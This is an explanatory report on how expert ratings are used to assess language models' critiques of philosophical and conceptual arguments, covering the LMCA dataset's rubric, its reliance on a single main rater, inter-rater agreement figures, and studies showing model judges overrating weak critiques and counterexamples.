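# Expert agreement as a test of AI critiques of conceptual arguments

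## What does it mean to check a model's critiques against expert opinion?

Language models can write an objection to almost any argument. When the argument concerns ethics, the theory of rational choice or the long-term risks of AI, there is no answer key for judging the objection, so researchers turn to experts. Some ask experts to rate a model's objections, while others ask the model to rate objections and compare its ratings with the experts'. What either method can establish depends on the kind of question in dispute and on how an expert's rating relates to the objection's merit.

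### Questions without an answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the right answer or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by putting forward arguments and debating them. Examples are whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is the best ethical theory. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, has been unproved since 1859, but it is not conceptual because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it and agree on what a proof is. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either, since experiments and medical records bear on the answer. Many subjects include both kinds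 of question. For example, mathematics can show whether a list of requirements for a voting system is consistent, but not which requirements the system ought to meet.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) explains why such questions are a problem for anyone who hopes to hand research over to AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher, is writing about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some research by a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. What he calls normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was good or a reading fits the data, but experiments keep correcting the answers, and mathematicians can check one another's proofs. People evaluating conceptual research have neither experiments nor proofs to rely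 on. They think and argue until they reach a view, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith puts philosophy and futurism in this category, along with the parts of alignment research that deal with threat models, overall strategies and critiques of approaches that nobody can test yet.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from other research by how it is evaluated, not by the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A commenter on the forum copy objected that the essay underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. That seems fair as a remark about science, but it doesn't affect Carlsmith's distinction.

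If conceptual arguments can be checked only by thinking and arguing, the obvious people to consult are those who do it best. This is a modest reason for trusting experts. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating conceptual work fairly weak, because disagreements in these fields are wide and last a long time. However, he wants AI systems to produce research as good as that of the best human experts, which is a lower standard than truth, and people ordinarily identify such work by having other experts read it. He concedes that when experts disagree about which existing work is good, one may ask whose opinion defines the top level. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), they hold that alignment research contains many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If they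 are right, adding more experts will not help much, because their errors will be in the same direction.

### One critique and three ratings

In an invented example, someone writes a text, the position, arguing that a promise stops binding when the person who received it dies, on the grounds that promises bind only because breaking them harms that person, and nothing can harm the dead. A language model, the critic, then writes a critique, which is a text that objects to the position. The critique describes a man who promises his dying sister that he will raise her daughter, then leaves the girl with strangers after the funeral. He has plainly done wrong, according to the critique, so the promise still bound him. Three moral philosophers, Adeyemi, Brandt and Costa, are the judges. Each rates the critique from 0 (it does no damage) to 1 (it refutes the position) without knowing what the others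 think.

Adeyemi gives it 0.8, because nearly everyone will condemn the man and the position appears to rule out that verdict. Costa gives it 0.1, because a man with a helpless child in his care would do wrong by abandoning her even if he had never promised anything. His guilt is therefore no evidence that the promise still bound him after his sister died. Brandt notices the same gap but gives it 0.4, feeling that an uncle who promised behaves somewhat worse than one who did not, which suggests that the promise still has some moral force.

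A critique is sound if it damages the position in the way it claims, whatever anyone thinks of it. Suppose Costa is right. Then the critique is unsound, and both Adeyemi's rating and the three-person average of 0.43 are wrong. The panel disagrees, even though one member has the correct view. Now suppose the girl's fate moves all three philosophers, and each gives the critique 0.8. Their agreement, meaning how closely their ratings of the same critique match, is perfect. But the critique is still unsound, because their ratings don't affect whether the man would have been at fault without the promise.

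People often use "reliability" to mean agreement, but *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a 2026 protocol for a review of measurement methods in health, psychology and education, distinguishes the two. Agreement concerns whether the scores are identical, and reliability concerns whether they can tell one object from another. For critiques, reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between critiques rather than from differences between raters or chance. If the three philosophers rate ten critiques, all between 0.30 and 0.35, and no two of them put the critiques in the same order, their ratings agree closely but are useless for picking out the better critiques. If the ratings instead range from 0.05 to 0.95 and the philosophers typically differ by 0.1 on any one critique, agreement is lower, but reliability is high because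 almost all the variation comes from differences between the critiques.

Validity is the degree to which ratings track what they ought to track, which here is soundness. Agreement and reliability can be calculated from the ratings alone, but establishing validity requires an independent measure of soundness, which nobody has for a conceptual question. Ratings that are mostly noise cannot be valid, but reliability is not enough to make them valid. If three philosophers all reward a moving story, their ratings of a hundred critiques will be consistent and repeatable, but they will measure how moving the stories are.

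### The model as critic and the model as judge

In the promise case, the model wrote the critique and the philosophers rated it. We can also give a model the finished critique and ask it for a rating. Suppose it gives 0.75, which is close to Adeyemi's rating and far from Costa's. Both exercises can be described as checking a model against experts, but the first tests how well the model writes critiques and the second tests how well it judges them.

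If experts rate a model's critiques highly, they find those critiques damaging, and to the extent that their ratings are valid, the model can write sound critiques. It may still be unable to tell its good critiques from its bad ones. If a model's own ratings closely match the experts', it can stand in for those experts on similar critiques, including where they are mistaken. For example, a model that had absorbed Adeyemi's taste for vivid cases would match Adeyemi's ratings very well. A model can also match expert ratings without assessing the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their dataset, LMCA, the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score respectably by recognising a style of writing.

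In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a simple definition and asked it for a counterexample. Another instance of the model then repaired the definition, and the cycle began again. Against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, the model offered a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, and all the raters accepted this counterexample. But over a sample of 60 counterexamples, the five human raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted only 32 per cent on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent when asked to judge them. Comparing each human verdict with the model's gave 300 pairs. The human and the model disagreed in 108 of them, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that the model had accepted.

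So people judged that the critic failed about two times in three. The judge's verdicts agreed with the human majority clearly better than chance, and about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But as a filter on the model's own output, the judge would have passed a great many counterexamples that people reject.

Some failures of judgement are plainer. One position in LMCA is a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but the premise is still a factual claim because it only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an older model,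 gave it 0.9. The same experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, according to which the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

A model could conceivably write that better critique and still accept the worse one. Philosophers have published a great deal on the gap between "is" and "ought", so a model may reproduce a standard argument without being able to check a faulty variant. A model can also see that the story of the abandoned niece proves too little without being able to find a story that would prove enough. One such story is perhaps a promise to burn a dead friend's diaries, where no living person loses anything if the diaries survive.

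Where answer keys exist, researchers have measured how closely the ability to answer questions correlates with the ability to judge answers, and at first sight their results conflict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations across models of 0.71 to 0.90 between accuracy at a task and accuracy at judging answers to it, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models on 21 tasks and also found that models which answer better usually judge better. But the link was weak at the level of individual questions, after controlling for whether the judged answer was correct. A model that could answer a question was not much more reliable at judging another answer to it. Each model also passed, on average, between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct, erring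 in the same direction as Opus 4.5 did with counterexamples. In safety testing, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found no consistent predictor of how well a model judges, and describes a model that behaves safely but is bad at judging safety.

These findings are compatible. A stronger model will probably be better at both jobs, but success at one on a particular piece of material is still poor evidence of success at the other. None of the tasks involved critiques of conceptual positions, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy.

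Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, treat judging critiques and writing them as separate abilities. Their index combines several tests of how models reason about conceptual questions, which so far include judging critiques but not writing them. They also describe a way to score the critiques that models write. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rating instructions and the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of the same position. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the accuracy of a critic's score still depends on how well the second model rates critiques.

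### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

All these exercises rest on the assumption that an expert can rate a critique without first knowing whether the position is true. Cooper and colleagues state this explicitly, claiming that on philosophical issues, evaluating arguments is easier and less subjective than evaluating final conclusions. They add that it is easier still when raters see the argument's context, and sometimes when they consider one aspect of the argument at a time.

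In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory. Bob might object that it judges acts only by their consequences, whereas people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than that in some well-known cases, such as when one person must die to save several from a runaway trolley. Or he might object that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody needs to know whether utilitarianism is true to see that both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. The infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases, and a bare version of the trolley objection becomes weak if she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive results. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory but will always rest on an appeal to intuition, while the infinity objection is easy to put in a form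 that is hard to dispute. Similarly, Costa could firmly believe that promises remain binding after the people who received them die, and still give 0.1 to a bad argument for that belief.

In support of the thesis, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides commonly agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Carlsmith similarly sees a reasonable amount of consensus in analytic philosophy on what counts as a forceful objection, and much less on the big questions, but he still thinks the remaining disagreement is a reason for pessimism. The point about textbooks also gives the thesis only limited support, because two philosophers can both teach an argument as important and disagree entirely about whether it works, and rating a critique requires judging whether it works.

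More direct evidence comes from a trial in which several of the LMCA raters scored the same critiques and then discussed their differences. By the end, they nearly agreed on how strong one critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The thesis predicts this, but it is a single case, among colleagues, after hours of discussion.

Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the thesis. If a position explicitly assumes that God exists and a critique simply denies this, a rater cannot score the critique without taking a side. Thought experiments cause a milder version of this problem. The story of the dying sister persuades readers only to the extent that they share the intuition it relies on, and people's intuitions about such stories tend to match the conclusions they already hold. The LMCA raters tried to account for what other people would find intuitive,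 but admit that their own intuitions still influenced the ratings. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations of a position or critique, though they acknowledge that other raters might have produced a different result.

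## How are expert ratings of critiques collected?

Each entry in LMCA consists of a position, a critique of it, and at least one expert's scores for the critique on seven scales from 0 to 1. A paper dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026 describes the first edition of the dataset, which has 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings by six people. Language models wrote 478 of those critiques. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset into a second edition with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

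Older collections of rated arguments are much simpler than LMCA. In several from IBM's Project Debater around 2020, each item is a claim with an argument of one or two sentences for or against it, and crowd workers either gave the argument a single score or picked the better of two. LMCA's positions range from one line to essays of many pages. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the group's post releasing an intermediate version, rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Even at ten minutes each, rating all 1,461 critiques once would take about 240 hours, and few experts will spend that long.

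### Where the positions and critiques come from

Eighteen positions in the 2025 edition come from DebateBench, a collection of transcribed competitive debates, and six come from machine translations of Catalan debates about whether to legalise surrogacy. A few began as questions from the American law school admission test, in which candidates identify the assumption an argument depends on or the fact that would refute it. At least one position comes from a blog post by a rater, Caspar Oesterheld, who also helped to build the dataset. The post is about beliefs about one's own place in the world. Other positions include a defence of ethnic quotas in housing and the claim that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn.

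The researchers used model judges to filter the model-written critiques, and chose some partly because the best judges disagreed about them. This is a sensible use of expensive experts, who would add little by rating a hundred critiques that every judge already scores low. But it means the critiques are not a random sample of what models produce. If one judge gives a critique 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the critique turns out to be poor, at least one judge has overrated it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up post from the LMCA project, therefore describes the weak model-written critiques as somewhat selected for being overrated by judges, though it describes this selection pressure as fairly weak.

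So the proportion of LMCA's model-written critiques that experts rate highly can't be used to estimate how often a model writes a good critique. For the same reason, a model judge may do somewhat better on ordinary model output than on LMCA.

### The seven scores

The experts rate each critique using a rubric, a written set of scales and instructions that runs to several pages.

| Dimension | What the rater asks | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
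|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | It would lose nothing that matters | It would collapse |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | It does not weaken them | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? | None of it | All of it |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique argues? | Hardly at all | Yes, with reasonable precision |
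| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? | None of it | All of it |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? | No, it makes independent points, even if only two | Yes |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It poses no real problem, or is too unclear to make sense of | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

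Centrality takes some arithmetic when a position rests on more than one claim. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that Z follows from either of them. Z then has a 75 per cent chance. Without X, that falls by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1, even if it attacks them badly, because how well it attacks them counts towards its strength instead.

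In practice, raters often cannot separate centrality from strength. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. The system does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater takes the target to be the claim that approval voting is a good system, and gives centrality 1 and strength 0.1. Another takes the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The critique refutes that claim, but the claim is unimportant, so this rater gives centrality 0.1 and strength 1. (The example comes from the researchers, but the numbers are invented for this report.) The raters' scores differ widely on both scales, yet they agree that the critique does little to weaken the case for approval voting, and multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.1 for each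 rater.

The researchers therefore compare only the product of the scales, both between raters and between a model and a rater. They keep the separate scales because these help people think and follow one another's ratings. A product of 0.25 means that the critique refutes a quarter of the position. If the position is a bare claim, a reader who had been certain of it should become 75 per cent confident. If the position is an argument, the critique removes a quarter of the confidence the argument would have added, so a reader whom the argument would have moved from 40 to 80 per cent should end up at 70.

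The product of centrality and strength is also meant to stay the same when an author adds a bad point to a good critique. Suppose a critique refutes a claim that carries 60 per cent of the position. A longer version also attacks a second claim, which raises the critique's centrality to 0.9, but the added attack fails completely. The critique's strength is then 0.6 divided by 0.9, or about 0.67, so the product is still 0.6. Even if nine-tenths of a critique consists of wrong arguments, it keeps full credit in the product for the one that works, but its correctness score will be very low and its overall score can fall too.

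Only arguments about the matter itself count toward a critique's strength, not appeals to authority. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical, a critique that merely reports that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0. Without this rule, a critic could earn credit by citing the majority view without giving a reason for it. Oddly, the rule means that LMCA's raters must disregard expert opinion as evidence within a critique, even though their own ratings are expert opinion used as evidence about critiques. A critique should generally also score 0 if it complains that the position fails to justify its claims without indicating which claims or why they are doubtful.

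For the overall score, raters start from the product and adjust it. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation might fall from 1 to 0.5 if its author buries it in vague and mistaken text. Two raters who agree exactly on how much a critique damages the argument can therefore give it different overall scores if one of them minds bad writing more.

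The instructions for reading a text set a strict standard for critiques. If a position claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, not that it is better overall, then the objection that it elects more extreme candidates is irrelevant. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique should score very low. A critique also gets little or no credit for a point that is already "priced in", meaning that the point is compatible with the position and anyone who would write the position plainly knows it already. For instance, someone who recommends a policy for one advantage presumably knows that policies can have drawbacks, so a critique has to name a specific drawback. But raters must imagine a reader to whom the objection is new, and must not mark a critique down because they had already thought of it themselves.

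These conventions are reasonable, but another panel could adopt different ones without being wrong, so an LMCA rating is a judgement of soundness under a particular standard of reading. For example, a panel that wanted to reward critiques for helping authors revise might give substantial credit to a critique that refutes one of two plausible readings, since the author would then know to rule that reading out.

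The rubric would also show that most of the disagreement about the dying sister's promise concerns the critique's strength. Adeyemi and Costa could agree that the critique is clear, contains no padding, keeps to one issue and attacks the conclusion directly. They would differ over whether the abandoned niece shows anything about promises. Having seven scales makes such a disagreement easier to locate, but doesn't provide a way to resolve it.

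### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

A model can go wrong when it applies the rubric, as shown by the argument that derives "Bertie ought to marry Madeline" from the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to and that all her beliefs are true. The experts dismissed the critique that finds a hidden "ought" in the first premise and rated highly the one that finds it in the second.

Claude Opus 4 gave the dismissed critique 0.9 overall, with full marks for clarity and for keeping to a single issue, and found no dead weight. Those last three scores are defensible, because the critique is short, precise and easy to follow. The model's mistake was to put the product of strength and centrality at 0.9 as well. In its explanation, the model described the critique as insightful for exposing a hidden "ought" in the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief.

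It missed the difference between making a moral claim and reporting that somebody holds one. "Aunt Dahlia believes that the moon is made of cheese" can be true even though the moon isn't made of cheese. Similarly, someone who thinks there are no moral truths can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. But they can't also accept that all her beliefs are true. Accepting both premises would commit them to the conclusion about Bertie, and that commitment comes from the premise that all her beliefs are true.

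Under the rubric, the bad critique targets something central, because the derivation would fail if its factual-looking premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief were a moral claim. But the critique does nothing to show that the premise is a moral claim, so its strength is close to 0, and so is the product. The two critiques make the same familiar complaint in much the same way. A judge that recognised the complaint without checking which premise it applied to would rate both highly, and Claude Opus 4 may have done this.

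The moon example settles the point, so readers can verify this case themselves and hardly need the experts' agreement as evidence. That makes it a good illustration but an unrepresentative one. Most critiques of conceptual positions can't be checked so quickly, and a reader who wants to know whether the model or the expert is right has to rely much more on the expert. The case is also a single error by an older model, so it does not show how often judges make such errors.

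### One main rater

Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher at Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 edition, and Oesterheld rated those 16. Every critique has a rating from at least one expert, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. With 2,140 ratings in total, only 679 are second or later ratings of a critique, so at least 782 critiques, or 54 per cent, have a single rating.

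The true number of critiques with only one rating must be higher, because many of the extra ratings are for the same few critiques. To measure agreement, the researchers had four people rate the same 52 critiques, and two more people rated 43 and 23 of them. This accounts for 222 of the extra ratings. If all of these are in the 2026 totals, at most 457 other critiques can have a second rating, so at least 952 of the 1,461 critiques (about 65 per cent) have only one. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives at least 614 of 951, also about 65 per cent. The dataset therefore grew by about half without any clear sign that second ratings became more common.

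The second opinions come mainly from Cooper's co-authors. In the 2025 edition, Oesterheld rated 209 of the critiques that Cooper rated, Alex Kastner 127 and Chi Nguyen 103. The other two raters, Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, took part only in the exercise with the 52 critiques. Raters first rate each critique without seeing anyone else's rating, and they usually discuss large disagreements afterwards. The dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so users can see how much they changed.

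For most of LMCA, agreeing with the experts means agreeing with Cooper. Epoch AI explains that the published score compares a model's overall ratings with the average of the experts' overall ratings, but roughly two-thirds of the critiques were rated by only one person. If Cooper misreads a position and gives a good critique 0.2, a model that reads the position correctly and gives the critique 0.8 will lose marks, with no second expert's rating to reduce the loss. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* even refers at one point to "our human expert", in the singular.

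One person applies the scales more uniformly than a changing group would, so a difference between two of Cooper's ratings is less likely to come from differences in how severe the raters are. With limited hours, the researchers could also cover far more critiques than if four people had rated each one. They checked her ratings on the shared critiques, and report that experts agree with one another considerably more than models agree with experts. But the check covers only those critiques, and close colleagues did most of it. If the group has a common blind spot, it will affect both the single ratings and the shared ones.

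### Style, missing context and access

Cooper and her colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The most awkward is that a judge could score fairly well just by using style to tell model-written critiques from the researchers' own.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a partial test of this. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, to predict the expert ratings. In one set of critiques held back from training, an expert had rated 100 at 0.1 or below, 58 of them model-written and 42 human-written. Before training, Qwen gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It rated 29 per cent of the model-written ones at 0.9 or above, compared with 10 per cent of the human-written ones. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high.

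An untrained judge therefore did not use the shortcut. If anything, it rated model-written critiques too highly, perhaps because they sound fluent and confident, or perhaps because the filtering had selected critiques that judges rate highly. Training might simply have taught Qwen to mark down that style, so the researchers tested the trained model on reworded versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model and its ratings hardly changed, so it had not just memorised particular wording. However, the researchers acknowledge that this test would miss any cue that survives rewording. Length is an obvious candidate, because a paraphrase of a long critique is normally long too. Results on Mandarin translations were less clear. The trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five trials, although longer training on one of the splits improved its performance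 in both languages.

Model-written critiques are also hard to rate because they are sometimes right by accident, making a correct point and then giving an example that shows no grasp of it. Under the rubric, a bad example should not usually reduce strength unless it changes what the critique means. It is often unclear whether it does, and experts who already know the good version of an objection can easily read it into a vague sentence. The researchers suggest using positions whose critiques have to convey a lot of information, since a hollow text is harder to mistake for a sophisticated argument than for a simple one.

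It is also hard to decide how much background knowledge a rater should bring to a critique. One critique of the position on choosing a deaf embryo relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. A child who would otherwise not have existed is not worse off, whereas a newborn who loses her hearing is. Many people find this view attractive, and the critique is fairly strong on its face. But philosophers have raised serious objections to the view, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score. The researchers tried to strike a balance but admit they did not always agree on where it lay. They also found strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to pin down. When they discussed a gap of less than 0.3 in that range, they sometimes found no concrete reason for it, while the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had one.

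LMCA includes few comments with its scores, so a user who doubts a rating often can't find out why the expert gave it. Only a small minority of the more than 1,000 critiques in the intermediate version concerned AI safety or decision theory, the fields the group most wanted to cover. The group planned to add more from those fields. It called the intermediate version "half-baked", but also rated it very high in quality by the standards of AI datasets.

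The full LMCA dataset is not public, so researchers who want to re-rate the critiques have to ask Redwood Research for access. At the time of the intermediate release, the group was willing to share about 500 critiques, mainly with people and organisations that it already knew or could vet easily. An independent panel could still re-rate a sample under those terms, and it would not need many critiques to learn whether philosophers from outside the group give similar scores.

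## How far do experts agree about whether a critique is good?

The most direct evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues' rating test of 52 LMCA critiques, a random sample covering 19 positions. Four to six people rated each critique independently. The raters then compared reasons and revised their ratings, in two meetings totalling seven or eight hours and also in writing. They had instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, though some may have deferred anyway.

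### What a distance of 0.1 means

The test measures how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings. The difference in overall score counts for half of this distance, the product of centrality and strength for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. A rater who was 0.1 away from the average on each of these measures would have a distance of 0.1. If a critique is very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count.

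Before the discussion, the six raters' average distances from where the group ended up ranged from 0.081 to 0.127, typically about a tenth of the scale. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, or about a sixteenth of the scale.

These numbers make the raters look somewhat closer than they were. The final average presumably includes each rater's own final scores, which pulls it towards them. Raters also seldom disagree about whether a critique is clear, contains padding or keeps to one issue. If they match perfectly on those scales, a distance of 0.1 means they are 0.125 apart on the other scales, which matter more. Comparing two people directly gives larger distances. Oesterheld's ratings were on average 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings on the 209 critiques they both rated. Nguyen's were 0.151 from Cooper's on 103 critiques, and Kastner's were 0.159 on 127.

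Haste probably caused some of the initial disagreement. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper double-checked most of hers, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges while doing this, but felt that they added little to the benefit of looking again. Her first ratings were also at a disadvantage because she had made many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The other raters mostly worked at around the same time and knew they were taking part in a test.

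Raters who give every critique a low score will be close together even if they can't tell good critiques from bad ones, so Cooper and colleagues also compared how the raters ordered critiques of the same position. When a rater ordered two critiques differently from the final average ratings, the penalty was the gap between those two averages. The initial ratings had an average penalty of between 0.007 and 0.024. Random ratings get about 0.17, though that figure comes from the larger dataset and is measured against Cooper's ratings. So the raters rarely placed a much better critique below a much worse one, which suggests good reliability. But there were few pairs to compare, because the 19 positions had an average of fewer than three critiques each, and the researchers advise treating the result with great caution.

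GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.169 from the final average, further than any of the people were before discussion. On the critiques Cooper had in common with each of her three main colleagues, GPT-5 was 0.20 to 0.21 from her first ratings, while the colleagues were 0.14 to 0.16 from them. The experts therefore agreed more closely with one another than with GPT-5, but that model dates from August 2025, so we can infer little from this about current models.

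### Two disagreements that survived the meetings

After the meetings, the vast majority of large disagreements had shrunk to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. This is a lenient standard, since ratings of 0.3 and 0.6 meet it. Three disagreements remained large. One was about how to read a text, and the raters still found each other's readings implausible. The researchers published the ratings for the other two.

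The first concerns the position that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free. On this view, a person is unfree only if somebody else actively interferes with them, so lack of money only makes people less able to use their freedom. The critique's example is two people who cannot walk. One was born without legs, and the other had hers removed at birth by a government that selects people arbitrarily. According to the critique, it is odd to say that the first is free to walk but lacks the means, while the second is unfree, because they face the same constraint and the second may not know that she ever had legs.

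The other position is that the state should use ethnic quotas in housing and, if these fail to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, should relocate households and pay them fair compensation. According to the critique, people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and planners shouldn't override it even for the sake of equality.

All four raters gave both critiques full marks for centrality. Their other main scores were as follows.

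| Rater | Freedom: strength | Freedom: correctness | Freedom: overall | Housing: strength | Housing: correctness | Housing: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Kastner | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The disagreement about freedom is over how compelling the story of the two people is. Someone who already thinks of freedom as the absence of interference can reply that the two are equally unable to walk but only one of them has been wronged, as that position implies. To that reader, the critique only restates the dispute. A reader who finds it absurd to call the first person free to walk will see a strong counterexample. Under the rubric, raters must also judge claims about what is intuitive partly by their own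 intuitions, so a rater who doesn't share the intuition behind the critique will mark it down for correctness as well as strength. Cooper's scores on both are far below the others'.

By the same measure of distance, Cooper is about 0.26 from the average of the four on this critique, while Kastner is only 0.06 from it. Most LMCA critiques have only Cooper's rating. If this one had too, its overall score in the dataset would have been 0.35 instead of the four-person average of 0.63. On the housing critique, however, Cooper's 0.45 is close to the average of 0.42.

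In the housing case, the raters mostly agree that the critique's claim is true. Oesterheld thinks it damages the argument least and Kastner thinks it damages it most, yet Oesterheld rates it as more correct than Kastner does. They disagree about whether the point is already "priced in". Somebody who offers compensation for forced moves obviously knows that people like to choose where they live, so the critique may add nothing new. But somebody who offers compensation is treating a forced move as a loss that money can make up for, while the critique's claim is that it violates a right. Whether this is a new point depends on how much somebody who writes a six-sentence argument has implicitly conceded.

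### Where the disagreements come from

Differences in how raters read a position or critique were among the most common causes of large initial disagreements, and Cooper and colleagues suspect they are the biggest source of the disagreements that are hard to resolve. For example, raters disagreed about the conclusion of Oesterheld's blog post on beliefs about one's own place in the world, even though Oesterheld was one of the raters. On one reading, the post argued that such beliefs matter even to people who sympathise with pragmatism, here the view that only beliefs relevant to action matter. On another, it also argued that pragmatism is compelling. A critique of pragmatism would attack a central claim on the second reading, but on the first it would attack a view that Oesterheld may be granting only for the sake of argument.

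*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives some independent evidence that raters disagree partly because they read the same text differently. Three people labelled tweets in search of enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.018 on the first batch of tweets and 0.454 on the third. It first rose when the labellers had to write out the premises and conclusion they saw in each tweet, which made it harder to label different arguments without noticing. However, it rose more sharply when the researchers restricted the task to controversial content, and the labellers were also gaining practice, so writing out the arguments can't account for all of the improvement.

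LMCA's raters also disagreed about how much a critique has to spell out before it refutes anything, and how much outside knowledge to bring to it, as with the critique about choosing a deaf embryo. Such disputes would be less common if positions came with more context, because a position that discusses the standard objections shows what its author concedes and what a reader should know. Large differences in correctness ratings were often easier to resolve, because raters had estimated by eye what proportion of a critique was true and one of them had estimated badly.

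This makes a single figure for agreement hard to interpret. If two raters are 0.4 apart because one missed a sentence, rereading it will resolve the difference. If they are 0.4 apart over the person born without legs, they may never agree, even if both were careful.

### Philosophers judging counterexamples

The five raters in Drucker and Mahowald's study of model-written counterexamples agreed much less than LMCA's raters seem to. They independently judged whether each of 60 counterexamples showed that a definition was too broad, showed that it was too narrow, failed because the definition already handled the case, or failed because the case was unclear. When the first two verdicts were counted as acceptance and the other two as rejection, pairs of raters agreed on 68 per cent of the items on average, with a range of 57 to 78 per cent.

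These percentages are less impressive than they look, because raters who reject most counterexamples will often agree by chance. The raters accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples on average. Two raters who accepted that share at random would both accept 10 per cent and both reject 46 per cent, so they would agree on 56 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement above chance as a fraction of the most that is possible. Raters who agree on 68 per cent are 12 points above chance, out of a possible 44, so their kappa is about 0.27. The ten pairs of raters had kappas from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27.

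One counterexample to the claim that neighbours live close together described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. All five raters rejected it because two miles can count as close in the countryside. Four of the five also rejected the claim that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, while the fifth found it plausible.

The raters split further over a definition on which accusing someone means saying that they did something wrong. In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. One thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered the case. The fifth objected that the definition could mean either saying that somebody did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong. The mother does the first but perhaps not the second. So here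 too, the raters disagreed partly about what the criticized text meant, although it was only one line long.

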